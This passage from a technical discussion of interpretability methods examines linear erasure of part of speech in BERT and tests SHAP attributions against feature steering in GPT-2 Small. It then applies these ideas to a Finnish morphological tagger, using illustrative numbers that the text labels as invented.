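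The random control does not rule out damage to a related property. Directions that encode part of speech may also encode word position or meaning, while removing random directions probably does a little damage to everything. The researchers tried to check this by giving BERT the correct label of the erased property and retraining its output layer. For the 12 parts of speech, this raised accuracy to 66 per cent, higher than before the erasure. They take this as a sign that the erasure removed little else. But the labels told BERT the part of speech of each hidden word, which it previously had to guess, and this could have made up for other losses.

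The experiments on number have a more convincing control. Removing the verb directions from a noun is the same kind of operation as removing the noun directions, yet it had little effect. The harm must therefore depend on which directions the researchers removed.

Erasure can also remove too little, because it targets only information that a linear probe can detect. After Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy when the words were visible. The later layers had rebuilt most of the information from what remained. If behaviour doesn't change after an erasure, the model may not use the property, may rebuild it in later layers, or may have used it in an earlier layer.

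Changing vectors inside a network also raises the out-of-distribution objection. No sentence produces a vector that lacks only part of speech, so we learn how BERT responds to an unnatural state. BERT was predicting words rather than tagging them, and it could use entity labels to predict a word even if a fine-tuned entity tagger did not use part of speech to find names.

### SHAP scores and steering

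*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* checks SHAP scores against interventions inside GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, using short film reviews as input. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses each internal vector from the seventh layer as a combination of a few directions from a set of 32,768. Each direction is a feature, and ideally stands for one recognisable property of the text.

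The researchers trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict from the features whether a review was positive. They calculated SHAP and integrated-gradients scores for each probe and averaged them over 2,000 reviews. Then they steered GPT-2 by increasing one feature at a time and letting the model continue from the changed vector. They measured how much this changed its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

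The table shows rank correlations between scores and steering effects for 116 features. The first column compares absolute values. Asterisks mark correlations that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Score | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| SHAP, neural probe | 0.28* | −0.16 |
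| Integrated gradients, neural probe | 0.28* | −0.05 |

A correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 is weak, and there is no evidence that the averaged scores can predict whether a feature pushes GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful". The correlations for size come from steering at the last word only. When the researchers steered at every word, the correlations for the neural probe fell to 0.21 and 0.15 and were no longer significant.

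One reason not to treat this result as a general verdict on SHAP is that the scores explain the probes' predictions, while steering tests what affects GPT-2. The authors chose this deliberately to learn whether the scores identify what matters to the language model. But a probe may rely on features that GPT-2 doesn't use, in which case SHAP could explain the probe perfectly and still fail the test.

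The second reason is the averaging. For a linear probe with weight $w_j$ on feature $j$, the average SHAP score is

$$\bar\phi_j = w_j\,(\bar x_j - \mu_j),$$

where $\bar x_j$ is the feature's average in the 2,000 reviews and $\mu_j$ its average in the 100 reviews that serve as the baseline. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the two averages differ only by chance. If $w_j$ is 2 and the averages are 0.31 and 0.30, the score is 0.02. With another baseline sample, the second average might be 0.32, and the score would be −0.02. The sign of the average score is therefore close to a coin toss, while the sign of the weight is stable. This probably explains why the plain weights predicted direction and SHAP did not.

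Scores for individual reviews avoid this cancellation. When the researchers switched features off instead of increasing them, these scores predicted direction clearly better than the averaged scores did, though still weakly. Among features active in the review, the correlation with direction averaged 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural one, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores.

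The numbers do not apply to a morphological tagger. Case=Ine is a named input that we can delete exactly, whereas a sparse autoencoder feature is an estimate of something inside the model. We can also measure a tag's effect on the tagger's own label without a probe. But the problem with averages may recur, since EXSEQREG's rankings also average signed scores after subtracting a mean.

### Combining the evidence on one tagger

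The joint Finnish tagger suits such a comparison because it receives the inessive case both as the tag Case=Ine, through the chosen analysis, and as the letters "ssa", through the LSTM layers. Deleting the tag removes the first source, and erasing case from the output of the highest LSTM layer would remove the second without affecting the choice of analysis, which depends on the lowest layer.

Two details from the BERT experiments matter here. Neighbouring words may carry information about the inessive case of "Kiinassa" ("in China"), so we should erase that information from their vectors too. We should erase only the distinction between the inessive and everything else, because Finnish has about 15 cases, and a procedure that removes one direction per case in each round would use up a vector of 100 numbers in seven rounds.

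Suppose the results for "Kiinassa" are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Change | Probability of a location |
|---|---|
| None | 0.92 |
| Tag deleted | 0.90 |
| Inessive erased from the LSTM output | 0.88 |
| Tag deleted and inessive erased | 0.45 |
| Tag deleted and random directions removed | 0.87 |

A method that removes one tag at a time would give Case=Ine a score near zero here, although the tagger clearly depends on the inessive. The tagger can do without the tag because it can also identify the case from the spelling, so the score is correct for the tag. It would be wrong only as a measure of how much the tagger depends on the case itself.

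The opposite conflict would count against the usual interpretation of the score. Suppose deleting the tag lowers the probability to 0.50, which gives Case=Ine a high score, but erasing the inessive from both the chosen analysis's vector and the LSTM output changes almost nothing. Deletion must then have lowered the probability in some other way, such as by making the tagger choose another analysis or by giving it a noun without a case. Before accepting this, we would have to check that the erasure was thorough, for example by training a non-linear probe on the erased vectors. If the probe can still detect the inessive, the tagger may be able to as well.

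The results of name substitution can seem to conflict with an attribution score even when both are correct. Case=Ine might have the highest score in "Kiinassa", while invented names in the inessive rarely get the label "location". The tagger may use the case only for names it already associates with places. We can test this by putting familiar and invented names in both the inessive and the genitive. If changing the case changes the label only for familiar names, the high score is correct for "Kiinassa" but doesn't apply to invented names.
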